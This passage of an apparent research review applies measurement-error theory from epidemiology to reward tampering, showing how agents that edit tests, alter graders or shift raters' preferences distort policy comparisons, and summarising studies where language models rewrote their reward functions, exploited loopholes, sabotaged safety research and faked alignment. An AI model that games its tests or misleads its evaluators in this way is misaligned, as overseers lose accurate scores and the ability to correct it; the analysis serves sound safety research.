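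Naming the cause is useful for agents because developers can often inspect it, as with a test file or a camera. Naming the cause also reveals differential errors that involve no tampering. Shahar suggests that a doctor's age might affect both how readily the doctor prescribes hormones and how often they examine patients, which gives the path hormones ← age → examinations → diagnosis. The comparison between strict raters in January and lenient ones in June has the same structure.

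Researchers can sometimes identify M but still be unable to adjust for it. Aspirin and stomach cancer can both cause bleeding, and bleeding leads to tests that detect the cancer. If researchers ignore the bleeding, aspirin can still affect the diagnosis through it. If they compare only patients with the same bleeding status, they condition on a collider and create an association between aspirin and cancer. Shahar calls this situation "close to hopeless". Developers who keep only the runs with unedited tests would face the same problem if the agent edits its tests mainly when it cannot solve a task.

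*Causal diagrams, information bias, and thought bias* (Shahar and Shahar, 2010) draws measurement as a chain of steps. Some steps copy a value, as when a person's height lines up with a mark on a ruler. Others assemble a value from several pieces of information, as when an observer looks at the mark and forms a number. Either kind of step can go wrong. Applied to reward tampering, this suggests that input tampering interferes with the copying and reward function tampering with the assembly. A diagram that puts all the error in one node does not show this distinction.

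Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement bias*, object to drawing any arrows into or out of an error node. They define the error as the difference between the recorded value and the true one, and argue that a mathematical difference has no place in causal reality. This objection has less force against Hernán and Cole, whose node stands for the factors that produce the difference. Li and colleagues instead draw a node for the measurement system, which includes the people, instruments and methods involved. For an agent, this would be the reward process. They treat the system as fixed, because a study generally uses only one, and conclude that it does not create differential error by itself. Tampering violates the assumption of a fixed system, because an agent that rewrites its tests gives its own runs a different measurement system.

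They also redraw the graph for recall bias. A mother reacts to her child's diagnosis, not to a condition that nobody has noticed, so they draw the arrow from the recorded outcome to the recorded exposure, Y* → A*. An agent that edits its log after failing may likewise be reacting to a failed test. The error is still differential, but the new arrow suggests locking the log before the agent sees the test result. That would not help if the agent could tell from its own work that it had failed.

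Li and colleagues conclude that all misclassification is nondifferential when the true exposure has no effect on the true outcome, which appears to contradict the test under no true effect. Their conclusion conflicts with the conditional definition, because an agent that rewrites failed tests makes its score depend on its policy, given the true outcome, whether or not the policy affects that outcome. The disagreement is about the label, since their graphs still contain the extra path between the recorded exposure and the recorded outcome. Redrawing the errors therefore does not change which cases pass the test, but it changes the arrow for recall bias and can split the altered-grader case into attacks on the input and attacks on the function.

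### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor tampers with the input to its reward function. Now suppose the robot is rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects, and it empties its bag onto the floor to collect the same dirt again. The sensor measures the dirt correctly and the reward function runs as written, but the designers chose to reward the wrong quantity, which is reward misspecification.

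Hernán and Cole discuss a similar problem with body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Researchers use it to measure adiposity, a loose term for the features of body weight that affect health. Weight alone would be a poor measure, because a person who weighs 80 kg may be obese if shorter than 1.60 m or underweight if taller than 2.05 m. In their graph, true weight and true height determine adiposity, while the recorded weight and height, each with its own error, determine the computed BMI. They list the choice of formula as a separate problem. Dividing by height to the power 2.5 might be better, and the distribution of fat may also matter. More accurate scales would reduce the error in recorded weight but would not correct the formula.

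BMI is an exposure in their example, but it could also be an outcome. A clinic might pay patients to lower their BMI because it wants them to lose fat. One patient might take a drug that makes the body lose water, another might lean on a rail while being weighed, and a third might change the formula in the clinic's spreadsheet. All three would lower their recorded BMI without losing fat. The drug exploits a misspecified measure, leaning on the rail is input tampering, and changing the formula is reward function tampering.

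The test under no true effect does not distinguish these cases. If Y is body fat, all three patients change the record by a path that bypasses Y, so the error is differential for each of them. If Y is BMI itself, the patient who lost water has actually lowered it, and the record is correct. Shahar makes a similar point about dementia. A diagnosis can affect a person's well-being and insurance, so researchers may want to know a drug's effect on diagnoses as well as on the disease. If they do, a study that counts diagnoses measures the outcome they want to study.

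To tell misspecification from tampering, developers have to ask whether the agent changed the measuring process. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as one kind of gaming, but an agent can also game the reward function without tampering, by seeking out situations to which the function wrongly assigns a high reward. The two problems need different repairs, because guarding the scale and the spreadsheet would not correct a bad formula, and patients could still edit a better one.

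A learned reward function can be misspecified even when it appears accurate. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies reward functions learned from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Such a function may predict new choices almost perfectly by relying on features that merely accompany what people value. If an agent that optimises the function then performs poorly by the true reward, the paper calls the failure reward misidentification. This can happen without the agent altering the labels or the function. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* treats validity as a property of a score in a particular use. By that standard, BMI might be good enough for a health survey and still fail once a clinic starts paying people to lower it.

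Shahar and Shahar object, more basically, that some of the things researchers try to measure may not exist. They give stamina and athleticism as examples of ideas that are not variables in the physical world. Estimating effects on such an idea produces what they call thought bias, because there is no true value for the estimate to approach. If "helpfulness" were an idea of this kind, a reward for helpfulness could not be mismeasured. Hernán and Cole make a milder claim about adiposity, that it may have effects but conclusions about them may be too vague to use. On either view, designers need to say what the true outcome is, for example that a program returns the correct results, before they can call a score wrong.

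### When the agent changes what people want

Measurement error assumes a fixed true outcome and a record that departs from it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that can change the thing being measured. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. Her ratings accurately reflect that satisfaction, but the assistant has failed by the standard she started with.

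In a second example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob at first values an exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each exposure at +100. If the system exposes him three times and records his rating each time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This is 400 too high by his original preferences, which give −300, and 200 too low by his later preferences, which give 300. It is correct if each exposure is judged by the preferences he holds at that step.

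We cannot apply the test under no true effect until someone decides whose preferences count, and at what time. If Bob's original preferences define Y, the system raises its observed reward through A → preferences → Y*, which bypasses Y, so the error is differential. If his current preferences define Y, changing them is part of the system's effect on the true outcome. Carroll and colleagues call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, meaning no single policy is best by all of the preferences he could come to have. They add that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard.

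Using the person's original preferences is not always safe either. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system that served his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences only once might keep encouraging unhealthy thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve. Each either risks undesirable influence or makes the agent so cautious that in many settings it can only do nothing.

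An agent can influence a rater without changing the target. If the agent convinces the rater that a broken program works, the rater still wants a working program. This is the altered-rater case, A → U_Y, and running the program would expose the error. If the agent instead persuades the rater to stop caring whether the program works, running it would show that it is broken but not that the rater's new judgment is mistaken. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs, emotions and preferences in a single variable for the person's state of mind. A graph with only that variable cannot distinguish a deceived rater from one whose wishes have changed.

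## How far can measurement error distort a comparison of two policies?

If designers have defined success and each attempt either succeeds or fails, we can calculate exactly how a judge's errors change a comparison between two policies. We need only each policy's true success rate and the judge's error rates on that policy. The calculation covers both honest mistakes and tampering.

### From true rates to recorded rates

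Let p be the share of tasks that a policy really completes. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it passes. The recorded success rate q adds the two kinds of pass:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = FPR + J × p, where J = TPR − FPR.

J is Youden's index, which measures how well the judge tells successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both at the same rate. A policy that solves nothing still gets a score equal to the false positive rate (FPR), and each percentage point of real success adds J percentage points to the score.

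For the judge that passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, J is 0.7, so a rise in true success from 40% to 70% adds only 0.7 × 30 = 21 points to the score. When both policies face the same TPR and FPR, the FPR cancels and the recorded difference is J times the true one. This nondifferential error therefore shrinks the difference but keeps its sign as long as J is above 0. VanderWeele notes that the sign flips if the share of successes the judge misses and the share of failures it passes add up to more than 1. J is then negative, and the judge passes failures more often than successes.

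The ratio of two policies' scores can be accurate even when measurement error shrinks the difference between them. If the judge never passes a failure, q is TPR × p, and the TPR cancels when we divide one policy's score by the other's. In the street experiment, the record keeper who missed half of the people looking up halved the difference, but in his records people were still three times as likely to look up when the investigator did.

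Now let the error rates differ between the policies. Start by scoring the new policy with the old policy's error rates. Its score then differs from the old policy's by J_old × (p_new − p_old). Next, switch to the error rates that really apply to the new policy. If these are higher by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, the switch changes its score by

δ = ΔTPR × p_new + ΔFPR × (1 − p_new).

Adding the two steps gives

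recorded difference = δ + J_old × (true difference).

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* states this identity for successive versions of an agent and presents it as a classical misclassification result in a new setting. If two policies are equally good, the whole recorded difference between them is δ.

### When the worse policy looks better

Suppose the old policy solves 50% of its tasks and the new one 45%. The judge passes 90% of real successes for both, but it passes 10% of the old policy's failures and 30% of the new policy's.

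| Share of all tasks | Old policy | New policy | New policy if its FPR were 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Successes the judge passes | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Failures the judge passes | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.055 |
| Recorded success rate | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The worse policy looks 7 points better. If both policies had an FPR of 0.1, it would look 4 points worse, which is the true 5-point gap multiplied by a J of 0.8. Its higher FPR adds δ = 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 to its measured score, so the net difference is 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07.

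For the recorded difference to have the wrong sign, δ must point the opposite way from the true difference and outweigh it after shrinkage:

|δ| > J_old × |true difference|.

In this example, a false positive rate above about 17% for the new policy is enough to reverse the comparison. If the new policy were 20 points worse instead of 5, the rate would have to exceed about 33%. Close comparisons are the easiest to reverse, and developers who test each release against the last one make many of them.

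The example gives no reason for the higher FPR, but tampering could easily raise it this much. Suppose the new agent rewrites the tests on some of the tasks it fails. The judge would have passed 10% of those anyway, so each attempt adds 0.9 of a pass on average. The agent fails 55 of 100 tasks and would have to tamper with about 12 of those to raise its FPR from 10% to 30%. Tampering with 5 would raise its expected score from 46 to 50.5, which is enough to reverse the comparison.

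Only the ends of the scale, 0% and 100%, limit the distortion. In the extreme case, an agent makes every test pass, so its TPR and FPR are both 1. Suppose this agent solves no tasks, while the old policy solves 50% and scores 50%. The agent is then 50 points worse than the old policy but scores 50 points higher.

Developers who see only the scores can ask how strong the differential error would have to be to produce them. VanderWeele and Li prove a bound for this purpose. If the new policy is at least as good as the old one, then

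true ratio ≥ recorded ratio ÷ the larger of (TPR_new / TPR_old) and (FPR_new / FPR_old),

where each ratio on the first line of reasoning compares the new policy's success rate with the old one's. It follows that if error alone produced an apparent improvement, at least one of the two error ratios must be as large as the recorded ratio. In the example the recorded ratio is 0.57 / 0.50 = 1.14, so the TPR or the FPR would have to be at least 14% higher for the new policy.

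This bound is a minimum and is often loose. Raising the FPR from 10% to 11.4% would add less than one point to the score. If both policies actually solved half their tasks, the new policy would need an FPR of 24% to score 57%. The bound is most useful when the recorded ratio is large and nobody can think of a way for the error rates to differ that much. It is less useful for ruling out tampering, because good tests have an FPR near zero, and an agent that rewrites the tests on a fifth of its failures can raise an FPR of 1% about twentyfold.

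### The same judge on different tasks

The formula for δ uses the judge's overall error rates for each policy. A marginally nondifferential judge has the same overall error rates for both policies, so δ is zero. A conditionally nondifferential judge treats both policies alike on each task, but δ can still be nonzero because the two policies may succeed on different tasks.

The judge that passes 95% of correct solutions to easy tasks, 60% of correct solutions to hard tasks and no incorrect solutions can even give an improved version a lower score. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the new version solves 10 fewer easy ones and 13 more hard ones. It is 3 points better, but its score drops by 1.7 points, because it gains 13 × 0.6 = 7.8 points on the hard tasks and loses 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on the easy ones. It would have to gain at least 16 hard tasks for its score to rise.

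A formula in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* covers any conditionally nondifferential judge. If the new version gains N₊ tasks and loses N₋ out of N, then on average

recorded difference = (N₊ × J₊ − N₋ × J₋) / N,

where J₊ and J₋ are the judge's average Youden indices on the gained and lost tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, drop out because the judge's errors on them affect both scores equally.

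Even when J₊ and J₋ are the same, a judge's average accuracy can mislead. Suppose J averages 0.9 over a whole benchmark but only 0.5 on the tasks where the two versions differ. A 6-point improvement will then show up as 3 points, not the 5.4 that the benchmark average would suggest. This could matter if the tasks at the edge of an agent's ability are also the hardest to judge.

A judge can also be marginally nondifferential, with the same overall error rate for both policies, even if its error rates on easy and hard tasks differ between them. Suppose each policy fails 20 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The judge passes 2 of the old policy's failures in each group, but 4 of the new policy's easy failures and none of its hard ones. The false positive rate is 10% for both policies, so the false passes cancel when the totals are compared. On a benchmark with a larger share of easy tasks, the new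 policy would get more false passes than the old one, which would inflate its relative score.

A nonzero δ is therefore weak evidence that an agent has influenced its judge. To separate the two explanations, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* predicts each version's score from its true results and the judge's pass rates for other agents that had the same result on the same task. The prediction accounts for shrinkage and for differences in which tasks were solved, and the paper attributes the remainder to the agent. It calls this split a prediction, not an established causal decomposition, partly because some tasks have no other agent with the same result. The remainder is also not necessarily tampering, since one agent's code may be harder for the judge to read.

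### Exceptions to the shrinkage rule

Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) argue in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that a study with nondifferential error can overestimate the true effect, although researchers often reason that such error can only weaken an association. The rule that it weakens associations describes the average over many repetitions of a study, and a single study can miss that average by chance. The rule also assumes that the error rates are exactly equal, that errors in different variables are independent, and that the error does not interact with confounding or selection bias.

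They simulated studies with errors in recorded exposure to see how chance affects the results. In one setting, each study had 10,000 people, half of them exposed. The exposure raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%, and the records classified 80% of each group correctly. The estimated risk ratio averaged 1.28 instead of 1.5, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the simulated studies overestimated the ratio, and 9% put it below 1, making the harmful exposure look protective. When the risk among unexposed people was 10% instead of 1%, both percentages rounded to zero.

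A comparison of policies has the same problem. In the example with an FPR of 0.1 for both, the worse policy scores 4 points lower on average. If each policy attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks, the worse one will still score higher about a quarter of the time, but with 1,000 tasks each, it will do so less than 4% of the time. If the new policy's FPR is 0.3, more data makes the wrong ranking more likely, because the worse policy then scores higher on average. With 1,000 tasks each, it scores higher in over 99% of comparisons.

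Jurek and colleagues also warn that sorting a continuous measurement into categories can turn nondifferential error into differential error. Their warning concerns exposures, but it also applies to a pass mark. Suppose a judge rates programs out of 100, each rating is 10 points too high or too low with equal probability, and the pass mark is 50. Half of the old policy's programs deserve 80 and half deserve 20, so the judge classifies them all correctly. Of the new policy's programs, 45% deserve 80 and the rest deserve 45. Half of the programs that deserve 45 pass, so the new policy records a success rate of 72.5% against the old policy's 50%. The ratings are equally noisy for both policies, but the FPR is 0 for the old policy and 0.5 for the new one.

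Outcomes with more than two levels create another exception. Suppose a failed task is worth 0 points, a partial solution 50 and a full solution 100, and the judge awards 0, 90 and 100 on average, regardless of the policy. The old policy solves half its tasks fully and fails the rest, so its true average and its judged average are both 50. The new policy solves 80% of its tasks partially and fails the rest, so its true average is 40 but its judged average is 72. The new policy is worse but scores higher, even though the judge ranks the three levels correctly and treats both policies alike.

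Hernán and Cole point out that when an exposure has several levels, even independent, nondifferential error can reverse a trend if the average recorded exposure does not rise steadily with the true exposure. This could affect a study that relates the number of checks in an agent's log to its success rate, if agents that run very many checks stop recording them.

### When the direction is safe to infer

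In the partial-credit example, the new policy has fewer complete failures than the old one but also fewer full solutions. The general results on when error preserves the direction of an effect do not cover mixed changes like this one, because they require distributional monotonicity. The guide *Causal Diagrams* defines the effect along an arrow from A to Y as positive in this sense if raising A shifts the whole distribution of Y upward or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of Y's other causes.

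Bulbulia summarises VanderWeele and Hernán's 2012 result for binary variables. If the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated and the effect of A on Y is distributionally monotonic, a positive recorded association implies a positive effect. For two policies and a success-or-failure outcome, distributional monotonicity means that the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to succeed on every kind of task.

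The rule for gained and lost tasks helps explain the monotonicity condition. If the new version loses no tasks, N₋ is zero, and a conditionally nondifferential judge with positive J on every task cannot make the new version look worse on average. Real upgrades may well violate this condition, since a new version can fail a few tasks that the old one handled.

When error is less well behaved, signed causal graphs can sometimes still determine the direction. An arrow gets a plus sign if its effect is monotonically positive and a minus sign if monotonically negative. The sign of a path is the product of its arrows' signs, and is undefined if any arrow has no sign.

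IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, illustrates the method with red meat and bowel cancer. A family history of the disease raises a person's risk (+) and is assumed to make them eat less red meat (−). The path through family history is therefore negative, and a study that ignores it will tend to understate the harm of red meat. If such a study finds that meat eaters have 1.6 times the risk, the true ratio is probably higher. If it finds 0.8, meat might be protective, harmless or harmful, because the bias alone could have produced the result. Reviewers can infer the direction of the effect only when the bias and the recorded association point in opposite directions.

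The same reasoning can apply to tampering, although this is an inference from the epidemiological results. Suppose the new policy tampers more than the old one, and tampering only turns fails into passes. The path A → U_Y → Y* is then positive. If the new policy scores higher, the developers cannot tell whether it is better, but if it scores lower, it is worse. The arithmetic gives the same answer when the judge is otherwise marginally nondifferential, because if δ ≥ 0 and J_old > 0, the recorded difference can be negative only when the true difference is negative. The inference reverses if developers lock the test files between releases, because the old policy then had the inflated score, and a new policy that beats it has really improved.

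These conclusions assume that the effect of tampering has a consistent sign, which may not be true. Training favours tampering that raises the score, but a botched edit to a test file could make correct programs fail, which lowers the TPR. In the gridworld with the camera, trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes the first four, so the arrow from the number of attempts to the observed reward has no consistent sign.

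The gridworld with changeable reward parameters is a more serious problem, because delivering a diamond can raise or lower the observed reward, depending on the settings. The sign of the arrow from Y to Y* then depends on the error node, so the path through the task has no defined sign. Tests that always pass remove the effect of real success on the score but do not reverse it. If developers know that an agent can only add false passes, they can trust a bad result. If the agent might also have changed the sign of its reward, they cannot tell from the scores alone which policy is better.

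## What changes when the agent is trained on the mismeasured reward?

Training reinforces actions that raise the recorded reward, including those that corrupt the record. The judge's error rates therefore depend on the policy and change during training.

Drawn out over time, the graph contains the path

policy₁ → score₁ → policy₂ → score₂,

and each policy can also affect its score through the error node. The statin study has nothing like the arrow from score₁ to policy₂. The clinic that pays patients to lower their BMI comes closer, because the payments give patients a reason to look for ways to change the reading. So would a company that tested thousands of compounds on a faulty liver test and kept the best scorers, since it would tend to keep the compounds that fool the test.

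### How tampering changes the error rates

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks when it works honestly, and the judge grades honest work correctly. The agent can also tamper, which never completes the task but always earns a pass. If it tampers in a share x of its episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task, then

recorded success = 0.6(1 − x) + x = 0.6 + 0.4x,

true success = 0.6(1 − x).

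The failures consist of the tampered episodes, x, and the honest failures, 0.4(1 − x). The judge passes only the tampered ones, so

FPR = x / (x + 0.4(1 − x)).

| Share of episodes with tampering | Recorded success | True success | FPR | Share of passes that come from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 54% | 0.22 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% | 0.71 | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

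Each percentage point of tampering raises the score by 0.4 points and lowers true success by 0.6 points. At x = 0.1, the score rises by 4 points, which the formula for the recorded difference separates into 10 points of error and a 6-point drop in true success.

The judge's rule for grading an episode stays the same throughout, but its FPR rises because the policy produces a different mix of failures. Developers who measured the judge before training would have found an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1, and might reasonably have trusted a later score of 80% when the true figure was 30%.

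A larger check before training might not help much. If the agent initially tampers in one episode out of 1,000, a check of 200 episodes will miss it about four times out of five. Tampering can also stay rare, and the record can look clean, for most of the training run. In a simple model where a single parameter controls the tampering rate x and training follows the exact gradient of recorded success, x grows at a rate proportional to 0.4x²(1 − x)². Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes almost ten times as long as going from 1% to 10%, which takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%.

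The 0.4 in these formulas is the pass rate of tampering minus the pass rate of honest work. If the agent succeeded honestly on 95% of tasks, the difference would be only 0.05, so the incentive to tamper is strongest on tasks the agent usually fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors in training, similarly reports that policies able to modify their judge learn to tamper most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

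Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) state in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a judge's error rates stay constant during training if its errors are random, but can change if the errors depend on features of the answer, because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them. We infer that this is a differential error created by training, because two policies from different stages can face different error rates on the same task.

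### When random noise is tolerable

Reinforcement learning largely copes well with random noise in the reward. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or a model checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to a task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

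Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO under the assumption that every correct answer passes with the same probability, the TPR, and every wrong answer with the same probability, the FPR. Wrong passes then raise the expected reward of all answers by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes this amount. The remaining difference between correct and wrong answers is proportional to Youden's index, J. In the simplest case, the true success rate p changes at the rate

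dp/dt = η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If J is positive, p rises towards 1, and a lower J only makes the rise slower. If J is 0, p stays where it is, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0.

To test this, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the judge's verdicts. The model started at 12.8% on separate validation problems. After 1,410 updates, it reached 20.8% with a perfect judge, 18.6% with J = 0.7 and 13.4% with J = 0. With J = −0.1, it fell to 0.16%. They also compared two judges with J = 0.3. The model reached 16.0% with the one that rejected 70% of correct answers and 14.6% with the one that accepted 70% of wrong answers, so accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

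*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studies noise that reverses the test results for all the answers in a group at once. If this happens with probability r, the training signal shrinks on average to 1 − 2r of its clean size, so 40% of it is left at r = 0.3. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.890 after clean training. When trained with noise, it stayed within 1 point of that score at rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but its performance dropped sharply from 40%. The comparison used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, so the true losses could be larger. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

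Even random noise lowers performance when training time is limited, as the scores at J = 0.3 show. Some developers also add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with this penalty settles at a success rate that depends on J, so running it longer does not recover the whole loss. The effect of noise also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which one model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without noise. Another model collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

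Random noise is usually tolerable if J is well above 0, training runs long enough, and nothing the policy does can change the chance of an error. Tampering violates the last condition. In the worked example, J is 0.78 when the agent tampers in a tenth of its episodes and 0.29 when it tampers in half of them. The agent gets worse in both cases, although it should improve according to the rule for random noise. That rule assumes that all failures are equally likely to pass, but in the example honest failures never pass and tampered ones always do. Training responds to this difference, even though the average FPR hides it.

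### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in a setting where they could check every answer. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect judge, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

Errors that depended on the answer had more varied effects. One judge accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned a reward and the models stopped improving. The researchers then changed the judge to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. The one-sided judge initially had a lower false positive rate but led to worse final performance, apparently because it pushed the models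 towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

Another set of judges accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so its performance levelled off below that of clean training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect judge.

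Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse answers containing the trigger are, by the true reward, than the average answer to the same question. Triggers that were common at the start caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually caused a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to become rarer and did little harm. Neither the initial FPR nor J contains this information.

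Policies can also learn to avoid wrong rejections. One judge rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate started near 1. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese, the rate fell, and performance recovered after a delay. Training therefore tends to increase the errors that raise the score and reduce those that lower it, which is a reason to worry more about wrong passes.

Not every repeatable error grows, however. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran something close to a two-arm trial with a preregistered analysis plan. Both arms trained the same small model on the same 250 programming tasks. One arm was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs, and the other using about 105 extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward, but the two arms differed by only 0.20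 points on new tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. In the arm with the original tests, 14.5% of rewarded answers failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter, a change too small to show a trend. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these failing answers were wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

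Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and measured how often answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The tasks with the highest rates were mostly the same ones as during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The untrained model was already writing the same kinds of wrong programs. They looked like honest attempts, and a search found no signs of deliberate hacking. A correct program and a wrong one that passes also earn the same reward, so when both appear in a group, the update does not directly favor the wrong one. In the worked example, by contrast, tampering passes every time and honest work passes only 60% of the time.

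These results come from short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report growing error in other settings. In Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), for example, a weak AI judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The survey concludes that the outcome depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the judge's errors.

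### When hacked answers displace correct ones

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions under which wrong passes take over. They use "hack" to mean any wrong answer that the judge accepts, whether or not it involves tampering. They assume that the judge never changes and accepts every correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the recorded reward in very small steps.

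Let h be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For each of three groups of answers (correct, hacked and rejected), let s be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that group more likely most quickly. Then h grows exactly when

(s_hacked − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + h × |s_hacked − s_correct|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also shifts the model from correct answers towards hacks. This might happen if hacks and correct answers share a confident style that rejected answers lack. The term can also be negative. The second term is never negative and grows with h if the directions stay the same, so the growth of hacks can be self-reinforcing.

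Suppose there is one possible answer of each kind and the model has a separate parameter for each. The formula's first term is then −1 and its second is 2h, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. In the worked example, the only parameter controls how often the agent tampers and does not affect how often honest work succeeds, so the first term is 0 and h grows from any starting share above 0. A rare hack may therefore lose share to correct answers if the agent can learn to produce them, but not if the agent can only choose between unreliable work and reliable tampering.

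The agent can do more correct work even as h grows, because the total number of accepted answers is also growing. Correct work declines when the shift towards hacks outweighs this growth. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout training when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers and fell throughout when they began as 50%. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, while the recorded reward kept rising.

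This rise and fall in the true reward is typical of reward over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving a proxy after the improvement stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 for learned reward models, and Moya and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the loss grows with stronger optimisation. Over-optimisation requires only that the reward function overrate some answers, so it can happen without tampering.

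Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how far the recorded reward can diverge from correctness, though the fine-tuning data contained as many hacks as correct answers.

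Some reward errors do no harm or even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and learns from exact gradients. An error can be harmless when the wrong reward is still below the policy's average, because training generally moves the policy away from that answer anyway. It can also be harmless when the initial policy almost never gives the answer. This second guarantee covers only a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer must be at the start.

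A reward error can help training if it scores a mediocre answer too low. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the policy was much more likely to give the mediocre answer at the start, training on the true rewards left it stuck on that answer for a long time. When the mediocre answer was falsely scored −1, the policy learned the best answer directly. The researchers found a similar effect in a language model trained to satisfy two writing constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both.

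Successful tampering raises the reward of a failed attempt above the average, so only the exception for very rare answers can apply. That exception fits the slow start in the worked example, where tampering in 0.1% of episodes has almost no effect on training for a long time and then grows quickly.

Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would produce the best language model after training. A measure of accuracy that ignored errors that were probably harmless usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4. To calculate this measure, they needed samples from the policy they planned to train.

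### Language models that learned to tamper

An early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues (2024), trained language models on increasingly serious ways to game a reward, beginning with flattery. When the researchers then gave the models access to their own reward function, the models rewrote it in well under 1% of trials, although training had never rewarded this. The result suggests that training on milder gaming can create the arrow from the policy to the error node, but it does not show that tampering becomes more frequent when it is rewarded.

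MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by exploiting loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be aligned. Training on the mismeasured reward therefore changed their behaviour outside the tasks on which the reward was wrong.

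In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured both the observed and the true reward throughout training. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that tested the answer. Passing the test earned the observed reward. A separate check against the original problem gave the true reward, which the researchers did not use for training. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, two learned to tamper and the other six improved at the task.

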